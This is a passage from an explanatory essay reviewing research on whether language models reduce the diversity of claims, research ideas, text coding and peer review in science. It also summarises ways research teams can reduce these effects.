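Here $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$, and $D$ is the effective number of groups. If a hundred claims are spread evenly over ten viewpoints, the entropy is $\ln 10$ and $D$ is 10. If 91 claims express one viewpoint and the other nine viewpoints have one claim each, the entropy is 0.50 and $D$ is about 1.6. All ten viewpoints are still present, but someone who reads five claims at random has a 62% chance of seeing only the dominant one.

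By this measure, most families of models have become more diverse since 2022. GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, still fewer than the 3,110 averaged by the top Google results (up to 40 pages per topic). The gap is wider in practice because users don't ask a chatbot the same question in 200 ways.

Letting a model search the web before answering raised the average from about 940 to about 1,600. The increase was largest for countries with diverse search results. A literature tool would presumably have the same limitation, since it can't summarise papers its search doesn't find. On topics from five of eight countries, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language Wikipedia. The local-language version was not a significantly better match for any of the eight. The requests were all in English, which probably explains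 some of this.

Larger models produced less diverse claims than smaller ones, which Wright and colleagues attribute to the larger models' greater capacity to memorise. Smaller models may also score higher because they make more mistakes. The measure counts false claims along with true ones, so a model that gave a different wrong date for the fall of the Berlin Wall each time would score as highly diverse.

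Models may also lead scientists to papers they would otherwise have missed. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* that reference lists in the health and life sciences are growing faster than before. They suggest that researchers in these fields have begun using language models to search the literature. The length of a reference list doesn't show whether the added papers are obscure or the same famous ones.

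### Generating ideas

A model that suggests research projects has learned from existing writing and from raters' views of what makes a good suggestion. Its suggestions may each be sensible but together cover only a narrow range of ideas.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in language processing to write one project proposal each, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. A model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers scored them without knowing which were human. They rated the model's ideas 0.94 points more novel than the human ones on a ten-point scale. The human writers weren't at their best, since 37 of them had come up with their idea on the spot.

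But the model soon ran out of new ideas. It generated 4,000 ideas per topic, and only about 200 remained after a program removed near-duplicates. This happened even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them.

The novelty ratings didn't hold up well either. In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas from the model and from humans, and reviewers scored the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the overall score fell by 1.98 points for the model's ideas and 0.63 for the human ones. Novelty fell by 1.05 points for the model's ideas and 0.01 for the human ones. Some of the model's apparent originality therefore came from how the proposals read.

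Newer systems still produce a narrower range of ideas than people do. For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 ideas from five models, which were prompted for novelty in each of five set-ups. They converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and measured the average distance between ideas in the same research area. The average distance was 0.554 for the models' ideas, 7.5% less than the 0.599 for human papers. GPT-5.4, the only one of the five that isn't a small open model, had the narrowest range.

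The models' ideas also stayed closer to the five papers they started from than later human research did. Some of that difference comes from how the comparison was made, because an idea based on five papers will tend to fall somewhere between them, while a human paper counted as later research if it cited only one.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) studied which kinds of research ideas models favour. They took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, identified four to eight earlier studies behind each one, and asked nine models for a new idea based on those studies. GPT-5.4-mini then assigned every idea one of seven types of research gap (such as a contradiction or a missing explanation) and one of seven types of method.

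Only 12.1% of the human ideas set out to connect separate bodies of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. The researchers report a form of entropy that runs from 0 to 1, and raising seven to that power gives the effective number of kinds:

| Source of ideas | Effective kinds of gap (of 7) | Effective kinds of method (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4 | 5.5 |
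| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.9 | 4.2 |

The task probably exaggerates the models' preference for connecting things. The prompt contained several papers and an instruction to look for gaps across them, which encourages ideas that combine the papers. The human authors had no such instruction. Still, a scientist who asks a chatbot for ideas may well paste in a few papers and ask much the same question.

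### Do different models have the same ideas?

Using several models would help if their habits differed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real users' requests, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. Depending on the pair of models, the average similarity between the embeddings of their answers ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may not provide real diversity if their training overlaps.

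Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these percentages mean less than they seem to. In answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from a different set of 43 models, they found pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs were typically already 70% to 72% similar, because the two answers shared a topic and a language and were similar in length. Some convergence remained after they allowed for this, since pairs in the original study exceeded 80% similarity two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

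Neither team has a human comparison, so we can't tell whether people would choose the river metaphor as often; they have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that a language model had written most of them.

Their own test of 15 newer models shows that the effective number can overstate diversity when some answers list several metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors, yet the effective number of comparisons was 6.2. Among the answers that chose a single metaphor, it was 1.9.

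### Coding texts

Social scientists often code text by giving each document a label, such as "hostile" or "right-wing", and then compare groups. If a model applies the label differently to each group, it can create a false difference between them. The partisan versions of RoBERTa, which judged misinformation from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets differently, illustrate how training text could cause this.

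Suppose a researcher has 1,000 posts by supporters of each of two parties, and 20% of each set is hostile. A model misses 10% of the hostile posts from one party and 30% of those from the other, and makes no other mistakes. It will label 18% of the first party's posts hostile and 14% of the second's. The difference is statistically significant but comes entirely from the model's errors, even though the model labelled 96% of the posts correctly.

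In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often coding errors lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts, producing 13 million labels. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from the original labels.

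The conclusions were wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and 50% with the smallest. Missing a real effect was more common than finding one that did not exist. The error rate ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology with some models and prompts. The rate approached 70% when a result was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

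By choosing among the models and a handful of rewordings, a dishonest researcher could easily produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. For 68.3% of those with a real effect, they could get a significant result in the opposite direction.

These figures cover every kind of coding error, and Baumann and colleagues don't separate errors caused by political slant from the rest. The high error rate for ideology fits the idea that a model's viewpoint matters, but ideology may just be hard to classify. The human labels used as correct answers also reflect the viewpoints of the original coders, so if those coders shared a blind spot, a model that reproduced it would count as correct.

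### Reviewing papers

A reviewer's viewpoint can affect what counts as an important question or a convincing method. Si and colleagues tested whether models could replace the experts who scored their research proposals. Two halves of the expert group agreed 56.1% of the time on whether an idea belonged in the top or bottom quarter, where guessing would give 50%. The best model agreed with the experts 53.3% of the time, and a reviewing system called the AI Scientist agreed with them 43.3% of the time.

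Finished papers are easier to judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time when given pairs of conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected. All these models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. But Si and colleagues point out that matching human agreement wouldn't be enough, because model reviewers could be more consistent than people while relying on the same misleading clues.

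Models and people also seem to value different things when they review research. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that model-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty compared with expert reviews. In Si and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, human reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but barely with feasibility (0.10). The human preference for novelty wasn't obviously wiser, given how far the scores for the model's ideas fell once people had carried them out. An editor could reasonably use a model to look for technical errors and leave people to judge importance.

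A viewpoint matters most on papers that divide reviewers, and models may be least reliable there. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred chatbot answers. Models' ratings matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed. This could be partly a statistical effect, since the average tends to fall near the middle of the scale when people disagree strongly, which leaves less variation for a model to predict.

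A model's preferences can also influence a paper before it reaches a journal. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which researchers sent AI feedback to some authors of preprints (papers posted before peer review). The feedback led authors to revise their papers, and over the following year their abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. If many authors follow feedback from similar models, their papers could become more alike even if every journal kept human referees.

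### Has science become narrower?

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (Nature, 2026), is the largest study of AI's effect on the range of topics in science. They used a language model to find 310,957 papers that used AI among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, measured by how widely a sample of them spread out in an embedding. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

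The 4.63% is a difference between papers with AI and papers without it, not the amount by which science as a whole has shrunk, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. Papers that share any one tool, such as one type of microscope, might also cover less ground than all the others. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) partly tests this. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most common topics was 20 percentage points higher among AI papers than among other papers, while papers reporting methods other than AI were as diverse as papers reporting no method. But "methods other than AI" covers many tools, so one would expect those papers to be diverse.

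Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data was a major factor in where scientists used AI, while a topic's popularity and funding priority had almost no effect. Data availability is a different cause from a viewpoint in training text. Most of the tools in the study were older kinds of machine learning, such as programs that classify images, which need large datasets but don't express opinions. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

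If missing data causes the narrowing, a tool that supplies the data should reverse it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, seems to have done so. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins whose structure was previously unknown rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. They found no such rise in early drug development.

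For language models, the best evidence so far shows little narrowing of research topics. Bekkerman and colleagues analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines. Scientists were clearly using the models to write, since 796 common words, including "underscore", became significantly more frequent after 2022. But the variety of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics, and although it fell in computer science, that decline had begun years earlier. Variety also seemed to fall in the health and life sciences, but much of that fall disappeared when the researchers removed 105 standard phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' contributions.

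*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) found that scientists worked across more fields after 2022, not fewer, and collaborated more with people from other disciplines. The study compares time periods, so it can't show that language models caused these changes.

Neither result rules out narrowing within a specialism. Bekkerman and colleagues measured variety by comparing random pairs of papers from the same discipline. If a discipline had 100 specialisms of equal size, only about 1% of those pairs would come from the same specialism, so every specialism could become much more uniform with hardly any effect on the average. The experiments on research ideas would detect this because they compare ideas within one area, but they leave out the scientist, who can reject a dull suggestion.

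Language models may also bring more people into science. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the growth of co-author teams in computer science sped up significantly in Asia, and note that the models make it easier to co-write papers across languages. If Harding is right that a uniform research community overlooks questions, the variety that new members from elsewhere bring could outweigh the variety lost to uniform prose.

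### What research teams can do

Using several models makes the ideas somewhat more varied. In Tang and Yang's experiment, the average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, which closes only about a third of the gap between the models' usual 0.554 and the human 0.599. Comparing models can also reveal problems, because a conclusion that changes with the model needs checking. Agreement is less informative, since the models may share a mistake. The benefit of using several models may not last. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) supports variety among models but warns that even a group of models can degenerate if they train on their combined output.

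Varying the prompt makes the most common idea less dominant. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in five other ways, such as telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. They didn't check whether the new metaphors were any good. In text coding, prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, so the labels still need checking even when the prompt is carefully worded.

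Having people code a random sample gives better protection against false findings. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone gave a false positive rate of about 10%, while mixing human labels with many more uncorrected model labels gave a rate of 30% to 40%. Using the human labels to correct the model's, much as researchers do with simulated respondents, brought false positives down to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Analyses that use only human labels also miss effects when the labels are few, and even with 1,000 labels, about 20% of conclusions were wrong. Human coding doesn't correct a bias that the coders share with the model, so the choice of coders matters.

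Disclosure lets other people look for these problems. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried. Current practice is far from this. They reviewed 93 papers on coding text with language models and found that 85 recommended using the models for this, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those disregarded validation. Disclosure doesn't correct a biased label. It also depends on honesty, because a reader can't tell a single planned analysis from the best of fifty unless the researcher registered the plan.
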